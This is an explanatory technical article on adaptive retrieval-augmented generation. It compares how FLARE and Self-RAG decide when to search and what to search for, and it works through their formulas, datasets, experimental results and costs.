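# Self-RAG and FLARE: how adaptive retrieval decides when to search, and whether models use what they find

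## What is adaptive retrieval, and why not retrieve for every question?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system fetches passages from a document collection, such as Wikipedia, and adds them to a language model's input before the model answers a question. Plain RAG searches for every question. Adaptive retrieval searches only when some signal, called the trigger, suggests that the model needs help. Two methods from 2023 shaped the field. *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presented FLARE, which searches when a draft of the next sentence contains improbable words. *SELF-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presented Self-RAG, which trains the model to emit a special token that requests a search.

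Retrieving for every question takes extra time and gives the model more text to process. It can also make answers less accurate, because a passage the model didn't need can lead it to a wrong answer on a question it would have answered correctly without searching.

### What the model knows and what a search adds

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the system picks one and adds it to the text. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability falls on "Paris". After an obscure actor's name and the words "was born in", the probability may be spread over dozens of towns, but the model will still write one of them.

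A model's parametric knowledge is what it can answer from its weights alone. This knowledge grows slowly with model size. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) asked 93 models with known parameter counts 1,400 factual questions graded by obscurity, and found that a tenfold increase in parameters adds about 16 percentage points of accuracy. Making a model larger doesn't give it facts that postdate its training data or facts in private documents.

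A retriever fills such gaps by ranking passages against a query. The older kind matches words. Its standard formula, BM25, which the textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Large Language Models*, sets out, gives a document points for each word $t$ of the query and adds them up:

$$\text{score}=\sum_{t}\text{IDF}(t)\times\frac{(k+1)\,n_t}{n_t+kL},\qquad L=(1-b)+b\times\frac{\text{document length}}{\text{average length}}$$

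Here $n_t$ is the number of times the word $t$ occurs in the document. IDF is larger for words that few documents contain, so a rare surname weighs far more than "born". The fraction makes each repetition of a word add less to the score than the one before, and the constant $k$ sets how quickly the added amount shrinks. $L$ lowers the score of documents longer than the average, and the constant $b$ sets by how much.

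Embedding search, the newer kind, uses a neural network to turn the query and every passage into vectors, and ranks passages by the angle between their vector and the query's. A passage about a "physician" can then match a query about a "doctor". Neither kind of search is always better. BM25 fails when the query and document share no words. *Think Before You Link* (Pengpun, Khanuja and Neubig, 2026) gives the example of names in Hindi or Tamil script that have to match English Wikipedia titles. Earlier studies reviewed in *With Argus Eyes* (2026) found that embedding retrievers do much worse than BM25 on simple questions about particular people and places, and that they generalise mainly to entities that were common in their training data.

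Whichever retriever it uses, the system adds the top-ranked passages, often between one and ten, to the prompt. The passages change the probabilities of the next tokens but not the model's weights.

### One search, many searches, or searches on demand

Jiang and colleagues give the example of a user asking for a summary of Joe Biden's life. A search using the words of the request returns general passages about Biden, which work well for the opening sentences. Later, the model has to name his university and give the date he announced his presidential campaign. The request mentioned neither, so the search didn't target those details and may not have found them. If the passages don't include his university, the model writes whatever its weights make most likely, which might be the University of Pennsylvania instead of the correct answer, the University of Delaware.

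A single search at the start is usually enough for a short factual question, because the question contains the useful search terms. For a long answer, the model also needs information that becomes apparent only as it writes.

One remedy is to search at fixed intervals. In the version that Jiang and colleagues tested, the system searches every 16 tokens and uses the last 16 tokens as the query. This brings in fresh material, but because the query comes from text already written, it may still describe the university when the model is about to write about the campaign. The system also searches whether or not the model needs information. *When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (2026) notes that this schedule becomes impractical for reasoning models, because their chains of thought run to thousands of tokens. At one search per 16 tokens, a chain of 4,000 tokens would require 250 searches.

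The alternative is to search on demand. In the Biden summary, an ideal system would search before writing the sentence on his university, but not before writing that he was president. FLARE and Self-RAG both make these decisions while generating the answer. A coarser variant decides once, before the answer begins. The survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026) calls this routing, and gives the example of Adaptive-RAG, a trained classifier that chooses no search, one search or several for each question.

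### Datasets and scores

Most of the evidence on adaptive retrieval comes from six sets of questions.

| Dataset | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Single facts, in questions that people typed into Google |
| TriviaQA | Single facts, in questions written for trivia quizzes |
| PopQA | Single facts about entities ranging from famous to obscure |
| HotpotQA | Combining facts from two Wikipedia articles |
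| 2WikiMultihopQA | Two-step reasoning across articles, such as "Why did the founder of Versus die?" |
| StrategyQA | Yes/no questions with unstated reasoning steps, such as "Would a pear sink in water?" |

Researchers score the answers in two main ways. Exact match (EM) is the share of answers identical to the reference answer after light normalisation, such as ignoring capitals. Answer-containment accuracy is more lenient and counts an output as correct if the reference answer appears anywhere in it. Some papers add F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. Researchers score the retriever separately by its hit rate, which is the share of questions for which at least one of the top passages contains the reference answer. Many papers call this recall@k, where k is the number of passages, although in information retrieval that term properly means the share of all relevant documents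 that the search returned.

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced PopQA, contains an example of how far these scores can diverge. The question is who produced the film *The Faculty*, and the reference answer is Robert Rodriguez. GPT-3 alone named Elizabeth Avellan and Robert Rodriguez, which is right by containment but not by exact match. With a retrieved passage, it named only Avellan, which is wrong by both. The passage still counts as a hit because it contains the string "Robert Rodriguez", although the excerpt in the paper names him as the director and doesn't mention a producer.

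The labels need watching too. *KARLA* (2026) reports "Exact Match" on a subset of 1,399 obscure PopQA entities, but its definition is containment.

### What a search costs and when it does harm

Mallen and colleagues paid $0.46 per 1,000 questions to run GPT-3 alone and $3.08 with one retrieved passage per question, nearly seven times as much. Prices have since changed, but adding a passage still costs more because it is many times longer than the question and the model has to process all of it. When they ran GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on their own machines, adding a passage almost doubled its response time.

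Whether searching improves accuracy depends on the questions. When Jiang and colleagues tested a GPT-3.5 model on 2WikiMultihopQA, its exact match rose from 28.2% without retrieval to 39.4% with one search and 43.2% with a search every 16 tokens. On StrategyQA, one search lowered exact match from 72.9% to 68.6%. In *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025) found a similar split between two sets of single-fact questions, using Llama 3.1 8B with BM25. Always retrieving raised containment accuracy on Natural Questions from 44.6% to 49.6% but lowered it on TriviaQA from 63.6% to 61.0%. Each dataset had 500 questions, so the TriviaQA loss amounts to 13 questions and may be partly due to chance.

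Retrieval can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. When asked who directed the film *Black*, GPT-3 correctly named Sanjay Leela Bhansali without retrieval. When its prompt included a retrieved passage about an American director named Noel Black, it answered "Noel Black". Mallen and colleagues judge that retrieval most often does harm this way, by returning a passage about a namesake or a different subject.

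Retrieval may harm newer models less. Pengpun and colleagues tested two versions of an 8-billion-parameter model on identifying which Wikipedia article a name refers to. BM25 retrieval lowered the ordinary version's accuracy from 83.5% to 78.6%, but raised the accuracy of a version trained to reason at length from 84.2% to 85.8%.

### The popularity rule

If retrieval helps on some questions and hurts on others, a system that searched only when it helped would do better than one that always or never searched. Mallen and colleagues were the first to show this for whole questions given to a prompted language model. Their rule for deciding when to search uses no input from the model.

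The PopQA dataset tests how a model's accuracy varies with the popularity of the entity in the question. Its questions come from about 14,000 facts that were sampled from Wikidata, a public database, and turned into questions with fixed templates. The facts are of 16 types, such as a person's birthplace or a film's director. Popularity is measured by the entity's monthly Wikipedia page views. GPT-3's accuracy rose with popularity for almost every type of fact. With retrieval, it did much better on obscure entities, but no better or somewhat worse on famous ones.

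The rule is to search if the entity's page views fall below a threshold and otherwise answer from memory. Mallen and colleagues set a separate threshold for each type of fact. They chose the value that gave the highest accuracy on three quarters of the data, tested it on the rest, and averaged the results over 100 random splits. The best configuration combined passages from Contriever, an embedding retriever, with GenRead, a technique in which the model writes its own background passage. It reached 46.5% accuracy on PopQA, 5.3 points above the best method that treated all questions alike. A response counted as correct if it contained an accepted answer. The rule also cut the cost of running GPT-3 by up to half. Models under 10 billion parameters gained little, because they could answer so few questions from memory that the best threshold triggered a search almost every time.

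Mallen and colleagues expected larger models to lower the threshold only a little, because GPT-3 answered just 19% of the 4,000 most obscure questions correctly, against 16% for a model with 20 billion parameters. That now looks too pessimistic, though the most obscure questions are still hard. In Li's test, GPT-5.5 correctly answered 67.4% of the questions in the second most obscure of seven tiers. In the most obscure tier, the best models answered only 22–28% correctly, partly by guessing.

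Page views are also a crude proxy. Pengpun and colleagues compared 15 measures of how rare an entity is, including page views and the number of facts about it in Wikidata. On average, only 37% of the entities in the rarest 5% by one measure were also in the rarest 5% by another. The best model on their task scored about 37 points lower on the rarest entities, whether rarity was measured by page views or Wikidata facts, so a rule based on page views would miss many of the entities the model gets wrong.

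The rule also works poorly outside PopQA. In *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG*, Marina, Ivanov and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on page views and compared it with a hypothetical perfect trigger that retrieves exactly when the model would be wrong without retrieval.

| Containment accuracy, Llama 3.1 8B | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Never search | 44.6% | 63.6% |
| Always search | 49.6% | 61.0% |
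| Popularity classifier | 49.8% | 63.2% |
| Perfect trigger | 60.8% | 73.6% |

The classifier searched for 92% of the Natural Questions and 15% of the TriviaQA questions. In effect, it learned whether searching suited each dataset as a whole, but was little help in identifying which individual questions needed a search. A perfect trigger would score around 10 points higher on both datasets, which is the most that better triggers could add.

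### Three steps that can fail separately

Even a system that searches exactly when it should will still answer many questions wrong, because the retriever must also find a good passage and the model must use it. Mallen and colleagues grouped the PopQA questions by whether GPT-3 answered correctly on its own and whether it answered correctly with the top Contriever passage, then measured how often that passage contained the answer in each group.

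| | Right with the passage | Wrong with the passage |
|---|---|---|
| **Right alone** | 24% of questions (hit rate 0.83) | 10% (0.14) |
| **Wrong alone** | 17% (0.88) | 49% (0.11) |

Out of 100 questions, GPT-3 alone fails on 66, and a perfect trigger would search for exactly those. The bottom row implies that the retrieved passage contains the answer for only about 20 of the 66, and that GPT-3 answers about 15 of those 20 correctly. It gets two more right when the passage lacks the answer. Adding the 34 it already knew gives 51 correct answers out of 100. Most of the remaining errors occur because the passage lacks the answer, which no trigger can fix.

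Final accuracy alone would not reveal any of this, because a system can guess right after a useless search or answer wrongly even when it has retrieved the answer. Van Duijn and colleagues therefore recommend scoring retrieval and generation separately. For adaptive systems, they also recommend counting how often the trigger searches unnecessarily or fails to search when it should.

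## How does FLARE decide when to search and what to search for?

FLARE (Forward-Looking Active REtrieval augmented generation) writes an answer one sentence at a time, drafting each sentence before finalizing it. It uses the probabilities of the draft's tokens to decide whether to search, and the draft's words to form the query. FLARE needs no training, so it can run on any model that outputs token probabilities.

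### Draft, check, search, rewrite

Each sentence goes through up to four steps:

1. The model continues the answer without any retrieved documents. It generates 64 tokens, which is more than most sentences need. The system keeps the first sentence as the draft and throws the rest away.
2. The system compares the probability of every token in the draft with a threshold, θ. If none is lower, the draft becomes part of the answer and the system moves on to the next sentence.
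3. If any token falls below θ, the system builds a query from the draft and retrieves documents.
4. The system places these documents in front of the user's request and the answer so far, and the model writes the sentence again. The new version goes into the answer whatever its probabilities.

In the notation of Jiang and colleagues, $x$ is the user's request, $y_{<t}$ is the answer before step $t$, and $D_{q_t}$ stands for the documents that the query $q_t$ returns. The draft is

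$$\hat{s}_t=\text{LM}([x,\;y_{<t}])$$

and the sentence that enters the answer is

$$y_t=\begin{cases}\hat{s}_t & \text{if every token of }\hat{s}_t\text{ has probability}\ge\theta\\[4pt] \text{LM}([D_{q_t},\;x,\;y_{<t}]) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

FLARE never searches when θ = 0, because no probability is below zero, and it searches for every sentence when θ = 1, because a model practically never gives a token a probability of exactly 1. For values in between, one token with a probability below θ is enough to trigger a search, so longer sentences trigger searches more often. If each token had an independent 5% chance of falling below θ, a 10-token sentence would trigger a search 40% of the time and a 20-token sentence 64% of the time.

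FLARE always searches at least once, even for a question the model could answer alone. Before the model drafts its first sentence, FLARE searches with the user's request and gives the model the documents it finds.

After that, the system keeps retrieved documents for only one sentence, then discards them so that the prompt doesn't outgrow the model's input limit. It drafts the next sentence without documents. Suppose a passage gives both Biden's university and the year he graduated, but the model's rewritten sentence mentions only the university. The year is then no longer in the prompt, so the model must either recall it or search again.

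### Turning the draft into a query

A forward-looking query is built from the sentence the model is about to write. Gao, Ma and colleagues (2022) proposed an earlier form of this idea, called HyDE, for ordinary search in *Precise Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval without Relevance Labels*. In HyDE, a language model writes a hypothetical document that answers the query, and the system looks for real documents with similar embeddings. The hypothetical document may contain false details, but Gao and colleagues argue that the embedding is too compressed to keep most of them. FLARE extends the idea to each new sentence of a long answer.

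Jiang and colleagues mostly used BM25, which has no such filter. If the draft names the wrong university, BM25 gives a higher score to every document containing that name. FLARE has two ways of keeping doubtful words out of the query, and both use a second threshold, β.

The simpler method masks the draft, deleting every token with a probability below β and searching with what remains. The other method writes questions. It extracts each span of the draft with probabilities below β and asks a second model, GPT-3.5-turbo, for a question to which that span is the answer. The second model also sees the user's request and the answer so far. The system searches with each question separately and interleaves the results into one ranked list. In symbols, when a draft triggers a search,

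$$q_t=\text{mask}(\hat{s}_t)\quad\text{or}\quad q_t=\text{qgen}(\hat{s}_t).$$

In the Biden summary, the model drafts "Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania". The probabilities below are invented for illustration, and each word counts as one token.

| Token | Joe | Biden | attended | the | University | of | Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability (invented) | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.31 |

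Jiang and colleagues used θ = 0.8 and β = 0.4 for most of their datasets. At these values, "attended" and "Pennsylvania" both fall below θ, and either alone would have triggered a search. Only "Pennsylvania" falls below β, so FLARE masks it and searches for "Joe Biden attended the University of". This query can match a passage about his education without favouring the wrong university.

In this example, the question method would treat only "Pennsylvania" as the uncertain span. Jiang and colleagues treat the whole phrase "the University of Pennsylvania" as uncertain, and their example question is "Which university did Joe Biden attend?" If either search returns a passage naming the University of Delaware, the model can correct the error when it rewrites the sentence.

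Small changes to the invented numbers show how this can fail. If "Pennsylvania" had a probability of 0.5, FLARE would still search, but masking would leave the wrong name in the query. If every token had a probability above 0.8, FLARE would accept the false sentence without searching. Jünger, Lovelace and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Augmenting Retrieval for Diffusion Language Models* that a wrong word early in the draft can also cause errors in the words after it, making the query worse.

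### Why a low probability might mean missing knowledge

The trigger only makes sense if a model tends to give low probabilities when it lacks the relevant fact. Jiang and colleagues took this premise from three earlier studies of calibration, which is how closely a model's probabilities match how often it is right. For example, when a well-calibrated model gives answers a probability of 80%, they are correct 80% of the time.

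The closest precedent is *Can Open-Domain QA Reader Utilize External Knowledge Efficiently like Humans?* (Varshney, Luo and Baral, 2022). Its system first answered a question from memory and kept that answer if the product of its token probabilities was high. Otherwise, it read retrieved passages, adding more until it reached a confident answer. More confident answers were more often correct, and the system matched the accuracy of a leading alternative with 18% of the computation. But the questions came from Natural Questions and TriviaQA, where an answer is usually a name or a short phrase. Nearly every token in such an answer is part of the fact, whereas many tokens in a FLARE draft only concern phrasing.

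Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that large models were well calibrated when they chose among lettered options, such as (A), (B) and (C). The researchers didn't expect this to hold when the model couldn't see the options, because it can split its probability between different wordings of a right answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". FLARE also drafts text without options to choose from. In a separate test on trivia questions, the average improbability of an answer's tokens helped separate right answers from wrong ones, but the two groups' scores overlapped.

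Kadavath and colleagues also found that models trained further on human feedback looked poorly calibrated until the researchers adjusted the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities. Jiang and colleagues tested FLARE on a GPT-3.5 model that had received this kind of training.

The third study, by Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), provides contrary evidence. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* tested whether the probabilities of three older models, T5, BART and GPT-2, were well calibrated on question answering, and the answer was "a relatively emphatic no". Zhengbao Jiang and Graham Neubig, who worked on this study, later worked on FLARE. One example question asks how to describe a person who had practised for months for a driving test. The model assigned a probability of 0.04 to the correct answer, "devoted", but 0.94 to its synonym "dedicated". Under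 FLARE's rule, a draft containing "devoted" would trigger a search even though no fact was missing.

The premise had direct support only for short answers, so extending it to freely generated sentences was a reasonable guess. The FLARE experiments tested that guess indirectly, through the accuracy of the final answers, and didn't measure how often the sentences that triggered a search were wrong.

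### Letting the model write its own queries

Jiang and colleagues also tried a version called FLARE-instruct, which doesn't use drafts or probability thresholds. It follows Toolformer, a method that trains a model to write calls to outside tools into its text. They couldn't train GPT-3.5, which was available only through OpenAI's interface, so they put instructions and examples in the prompt instead. One example, about the colours of Ghana's flag, reads "Red is for [Search(Ghana flag red meaning)] the blood of martyrs". The prompt then gives examples of the task, such as answering a two-step question, and asks the model to combine searching with doing the task. When the model writes a search command, the system stops it, runs the query and places the results before the user's request.

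The model tended to write too few search commands, but writing too many disrupted the answer. To get more searches, the researchers added 2.0 to the score of "[" before converting the scores to probabilities. This multiplies the odds of a bracket by about 7.4. To prevent consecutive searches, they deleted each command from the text once the system had used it and blocked the bracket for the next few tokens.

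Even with these corrections, FLARE-instruct reached only 42.4% exact match on 2WikiMultihopQA, slightly below searching every 16 tokens (43.2%) and further below the version with drafts (51.0%). Jiang and colleagues concluded that general instructions and a few examples are a poor way to teach a model to write search queries. Question decomposition, which uses examples written specially for the task, did better, at 47.8%. It shows the model worked answers that contain follow-up questions, such as "How old was Theodor Haecker when he died?", and searches whenever the model writes a follow-up question. However, someone has to write new examples for every kind of task.

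### The 2023 experiments

The main experiments used text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model, in April 2023. Jiang and colleagues reimplemented the competing methods with the same model and retrieval settings, so the methods differed only in when they searched and what they searched for. The model wrote out its reasoning before the final answer. For "Why did the founder of Versus die?", a good output first names Gianni Versace, then describes how he was shot in Miami Beach, and ends with the final answer, "shot", which is the only part that counts towards exact match.

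| Exact match, text-davinci-003 | 2WikiMultihopQA | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 28.2% | 72.9% |
| One search, using the question | 39.4% | 68.6% |
| Search every 16 tokens, using the last 16 | 43.2% | 71.2% |
| Search every sentence, using the previous one | 39.0% | 71.0% |
| Question decomposition | 47.8% | not reported |
| FLARE-instruct | 42.4% | not reported |
| FLARE | 51.0% | 77.3% |

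On 2WikiMultihopQA, FLARE's lead over a single search is large, at 58 of the 500 questions. Its lead over question decomposition is 16 questions.

StrategyQA is the more interesting case for adaptive retrieval because FLARE was the only search method that made the model more accurate than it was alone, while all the others made it less accurate. FLARE answered about 177 of the 229 questions correctly, compared with about 167 for the model alone and about 157 for the single-search system. With so few questions, FLARE's 10-question lead over the model alone could easily be partly due to chance.

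The other two datasets require longer outputs. ASQA contains ambiguous questions. For example, a full answer to where the Philadelphia Eagles play their home games covers the city, the sports complex and the stadium. Jiang and colleagues also tested a version with a hint about what was ambiguous. The task in WikiAsp is to summarize a topic under given headings. The system searched the web with Bing, excluding Wikipedia and several sites that copy it, and they scored the summaries with UniEval, an automatic measure of factual consistency.

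| | ASQA (exact match) | ASQA with hint (exact match) | WikiAsp (UniEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 33.8 | 40.1 | 47.1 |
| One search | 40.0 | 43.2 | 52.4 |
| Search every sentence, using the previous one | 39.9 | 44.7 | 52.6 |
| FLARE | 41.3 | 46.2 | 53.4 |

FLARE scored highest on all three, but a single search brought most of the improvement. On ASQA without the hint, a single search added 6.2 points and FLARE added another 1.3. This is a little surprising, since long answers were the reason for searching repeatedly. Jiang and colleagues suggest that open-ended tasks are harder to write for and to score. Even people often can't tell which part of an ASQA question is ambiguous, and the hint widened FLARE's lead over a single search to 3 points.

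### Better queries or better timing?

FLARE changes both when the system searches and what it searches for, so we can't tell from its overall scores which change matters. Jiang and colleagues ran further tests that partly separate the two effects.

To test the effect of the query alone, the FLARE paper compared two systems that ran a search for every sentence they generated. One used the whole previous sentence as the query, and the other used the whole draft of the next sentence.

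| Query, searching for every sentence | 2WikiMultihopQA | ASQA with hint |
|---|---|---|
| Previous sentence | 39.0% | 42.5% |
| Next sentence | 48.8% | 45.9% |

On 2WikiMultihopQA, searching before every sentence, with the previous sentence as the query, did no better than searching once at the start. A question from the prompt, whether Kurram Garhi and Trojkrsti are in the same country, shows why. After the model has written that Kurram Garhi is in Pakistan, that sentence is useless as a query for Trojkrsti, while a draft of the next sentence will include the name Trojkrsti even if the country is wrong. Using more of the past text didn't help either. Queries of the last 16 and 32 tokens scored 43.2% and 43.6%, but 48 tokens lowered the score to 40.0% and the entire answer so far lowered it to 39.0%.

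Masking added a smaller gain. Exact match on 2WikiMultihopQA was 48.8% with no masking (β = 0), 49.8% at β = 0.2 and 51.0% at β = 0.4. It then fell to 50.6% at β = 0.6, presumably because heavier masking also removes useful words. The best setting beat no masking by only 11 questions out of 500. Masking and writing questions performed almost equally well. On ASQA with the hint, questions scored 46.2% and masking 45.7%, and on WikiAsp both scored 53.4. Masking takes less computation because it doesn't need the second model.

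In this test, the unmasked system scored exactly the same on exact match and the three other reported measures as the system that searched for every sentence, using the upcoming sentence as the query. Either the two results come from the same run, or skipping searches for confident sentences made no difference. In both cases, FLARE's gain on 2WikiMultihopQA appears to come from better queries, with little or nothing from better timing.

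Jiang and colleagues' test of the trigger fits this reading. They raised θ from 0 to 1 and plotted exact match against the share of sentences that triggered a search. On 2WikiMultihopQA, accuracy rose until about 60% of sentences triggered a search, then levelled off. The trigger could therefore skip up to two fifths of the searches without lowering accuracy, but it didn't make the answers better than searching every time. On StrategyQA, accuracy fell once the share passed 50%, so there the trigger also kept unhelpful documents from making answers worse. *DRAGIN* (Su, Tang and colleagues, 2024) reported similarly mixed results on other models, rating FLARE's queries well but its timing "far from perfect".

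The best threshold also depends on the task. Jiang and colleagues tuned it on separate development questions, choosing 0.8 for three of the datasets but 0.4 for StrategyQA, where searching was riskier. Repeating this tuning for a new task requires questions with known answers. A service that receives both kinds of question would have to compromise on one value or sort the questions by type first.

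### Where it didn't help, and what it costs

FLARE brought no significant gain on two further datasets. In Wizard of Wikipedia, the model writes conversational turns that average about 20 tokens, which leaves little room for a second search to help. On ELI5, neither FLARE nor a single search did significantly better than no retrieval, even though the dataset asks for in-depth answers to open-ended questions, which seems to be the kind of task FLARE was built for. Jiang and colleagues point to known difficulties in tying ELI5 answers to retrieved documents and in scoring them.

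FLARE also takes a lot of computation. An answer of ten sentences, six of which trigger a search, takes sixteen rounds of generation and seven searches, including the opening one, while plain RAG needs one of each. Using a model to write the search questions adds more calls. And because the documents come first in the prompt, a simple implementation must reprocess the request and the answer so far each time the documents change. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a model designed to encode the documents separately could avoid this. When Jünger and colleagues ran FLARE on a 7-billion-parameter model, it took about twice as long per question as answering with a single search.

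Access to token probabilities is another obstacle to using FLARE. OpenAI set 4 January 2024 as the date for withdrawing text-davinci-003, so nobody can now repeat the original experiments exactly. Some of its later models don't provide these probabilities. A thread on the company's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message that they "are not supported with reasoning models". Anyone running a model with downloadable weights can still read the probabilities directly and use FLARE as Jiang and colleagues described it.

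## How does Self-RAG decide when to search and judge what it found?

Self-RAG trains a language model to decide when to search. Asai and colleagues added special symbols called reflection tokens to the model's vocabulary and fine-tuned it to write them among the words of its answer. One type calls for a search. The others grade the retrieved passage, the sentence the model writes from it and the finished answer, and the system uses these grades to choose between alternative sentences. Unlike FLARE, Self-RAG needs a model whose weights the developer can retrain.

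### Four types of reflection token

The model writes its answer in segments, which were single sentences in all the experiments.

| Type | What the model bases it on | Possible values | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | The request and the answer so far | Yes, No, Continue | Whether to search before the next sentence |
| IsRel | The request and one passage | Relevant, Irrelevant | Whether the passage has useful information for the request |
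| IsSup | The request, the passage and the new sentence | Fully supported, Partially supported, No support | How much of the sentence the passage backs up |
| IsUse | The request and the answer | 5 (best) to 1 | How helpful the answer is as a response |

The Continue value means that the current passage still has material for another sentence. In a biography of the footballer Ronaldinho, the model searched once and wrote three sentences from the same passage, whereas FLARE would have discarded the passage after the first sentence.

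IsRel requires more than a shared topic. In one labelled example, the question is how old a person must be to run for the US House of Representatives. The passage gives the age requirement for the Senate, so it is labelled Irrelevant.

Neither IsSup nor IsUse measures whether the answer is true. IsSup compares a sentence only with the passage, so a sentence copied from a mistaken passage counts as fully supported. IsUse measures whether the answer seems to answer the request well. For example, the statement that Boris Johnson was the UK's prime minister from 2019 to 2022 is correct, but it gets only a 2 when the question is who was prime minister in 2023.

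### Training: from GPT-4's labels to the finished model

Labelling every sentence in a large training set by hand would be expensive, so Asai and colleagues used GPT-4 to label a sample. They wrote separate instructions for each type of token and collected between 3,831 (IsUse) and 19,317 (IsRel) labels per type. They checked 20 labels of each type themselves and agreed with GPT-4 on 95% of the Retrieve and IsRel labels, 90% for IsSup and 80% for IsUse.

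Self-RAG used GPT-4's labels to train a second model, the critic, which started from Llama 2 7B. On held-out examples, the critic matched GPT-4's labels 93.8% of the time for Retrieve and 93.5% for IsSup, but only 80.2% for IsRel and 73.5% for IsUse. Many of the IsUse disagreements were between a 4 and a 5.

The critic then annotated 145,619 examples, each a request paired with a reference answer. About 63% came from general instruction datasets, which include requests for poems and advice. The rest came from datasets whose requests need factual knowledge, such as Natural Questions and ASQA. For each example, the critic predicted whether a search would help. If so, the system retrieved passages using the request and the whole reference answer as the query, and the critic marked which sentences of the answer needed a passage.

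For each of those sentences, the system inserted the highest-ranked passage that the critic graded as relevant and at least partly supporting the sentence. If no passage qualified, it inserted a random one along with its poor grades. The training data therefore includes good sentences that follow useless passages, which could teach the model to ignore such passages.

Finally, Asai and colleagues trained the generator, the model that answers requests, on this annotated text. With $x$ for the request, $y$ for the answer and $r$ for the reflection tokens, the training objective is

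$$\max_{\mathcal{M}}\;\mathbb{E}\,\log p_{\mathcal{M}}(y,r\mid x).$$

The generator $\mathcal{M}$ learns through ordinary next-token training to give a high probability to each answer token and reflection token. Its input includes the inserted passages, but the researchers masked them out of the loss, the quantity that training reduces. The generator therefore learns to write sentences that follow from a passage, but not to write the passage itself, which the retriever will supply. It also learns to produce the grades, so the system doesn't need the critic after training.

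The search queries used to build the training data contained the reference answer, which gave those searches an advantage. When Self-RAG answers a new request, its query contains only the request and the previous sentence. Self-RAG has no equivalent of FLARE's forward-looking query, the part of FLARE that seemed to help most.

### What the Retrieve token learns

GPT-4 was instructed to label whether finding documents on the web would help to produce a better response. A perfect trigger would search only when the model would be wrong without them. One worked example, "What is the capital of France?", was labelled Yes, with the explanation that the fact is widely known but documents can still help. The examples labelled No included writing a short story, putting words in order and finding the area of a circle.

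GPT-4 wrote the retrieval labels without information about which questions Llama 2 could answer without retrieval. The labels therefore depend on the kind of request. A question about Paris gets the same label as one about an obscure village, and a model with 7 billion parameters would get the same labels as one ten times larger. FLARE's trigger is noisy, but it uses a signal from the model that has to answer. Self-RAG's generator might still learn some connection between the Retrieve token and what it can answer without retrieval, but the labels don't reward it for doing so.

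### Searching and choosing a sentence

There are two ways to use the finished model's Retrieve token. The simpler one is to search whenever the model writes Yes. The other compares the probabilities of Yes and No with a threshold, δ, and searches if

$$\frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{Yes})+p(\text{No})}>\delta.$$

Raising δ makes Self-RAG search less often, which is the opposite of what raising θ does in FLARE. Asai and colleagues set δ to 0.2 for most tasks, explicitly to encourage frequent retrieval. At that value, the system searches even when the model assigns No almost four times the probability of Yes. For ASQA, where answers need citations, they set δ to 0, so the system searched every time.

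After a search, the model reads each passage separately and writes one candidate sentence from each. The system scores the candidates and keeps the best two. For the next sentence, it extends both partial answers, so five passages give up to ten new candidates, and it again keeps the best two. This is a beam search over sentences with a beam width of 2. The system returns the complete answer with the highest score.

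The score of a candidate $y_t$ written from passage $d$ is the sentence's probability plus a weighted sum of the grades. With the default weights, it is

$$f=p(y_t\mid x,d,y_{<t})+1.0\,s_{\text{IsRel}}+1.0\,s_{\text{IsSup}}+0.5\,s_{\text{IsUse}}.$$

The system doesn't simply read off the grade that the model writes. It takes the probabilities of all the values of a type, rescales them to add up to 1, and calculates

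$$\begin{aligned}
s_{\text{IsRel}}&=p(\text{Relevant})\\
s_{\text{IsSup}}&=p(\text{Fully})+0.5\,p(\text{Partially})\\
s_{\text{IsUse}}&=p(5)+0.5\,p(4)-0.5\,p(2)-p(1).
\end{aligned}$$

A usefulness grade of 3 adds nothing to the score, and lower grades reduce it. The sentence's own probability can add at most 1, while the three grades together can add up to 2.5, so the grades can outweigh a large difference in probability between sentences.

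Suppose a user asks which university Joe Biden attended, and the retriever returns two passages. Passage A is about his professorship at the University of Pennsylvania, and passage B is about his education. The numbers below are invented.

| | From passage A | From passage B |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate sentence | Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania. | Biden attended the University of Delaware. |
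| Probability of the sentence | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| IsRel score | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| IsSup score | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| IsUse score, times 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| **Total** | **2.10** | **2.60** |

The IsSup score of 0.25 comes from probabilities of 0.10 for full support, 0.30 for partial support and 0.60 for none. The model assigns the Pennsylvania sentence a higher probability, but passage A doesn't support it, so the Delaware sentence gets the higher total. Without the IsSup term, the false Pennsylvania sentence would score 1.85 and the Delaware sentence 1.70.

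Developers can change the weight of each grade without retraining the model. When Asai and colleagues raised the weight of IsSup on ASQA, the citations became more accurate but the text less fluent. The system can also use a grade as a strict rule and discard every candidate that the model marks as unsupported. Under the ordinary scoring, the system always picks a candidate, even if all the passages are poor.

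### Reading one passage at a time

Plain RAG puts all the retrieved passages into one prompt, so a passage about a different person with the same name can affect how the model uses the correct passage. Self-RAG writes each candidate sentence from a prompt with a single new passage. A misleading passage can still produce a bad candidate, but it can't affect the candidates written from other passages, and the bad candidate reaches the user only if it gets the highest score.

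The drawback is that a single sentence can't combine facts from two passages. For "Why did the founder of Versus die?", one passage may name Gianni Versace as the founder and another may describe how he was shot. Self-RAG can link them only by writing a sentence that names him, then searching again and writing the next sentence from the second passage. In the experiments with short answers, the system typically retrieved only once, so it usually couldn't link passages this way.

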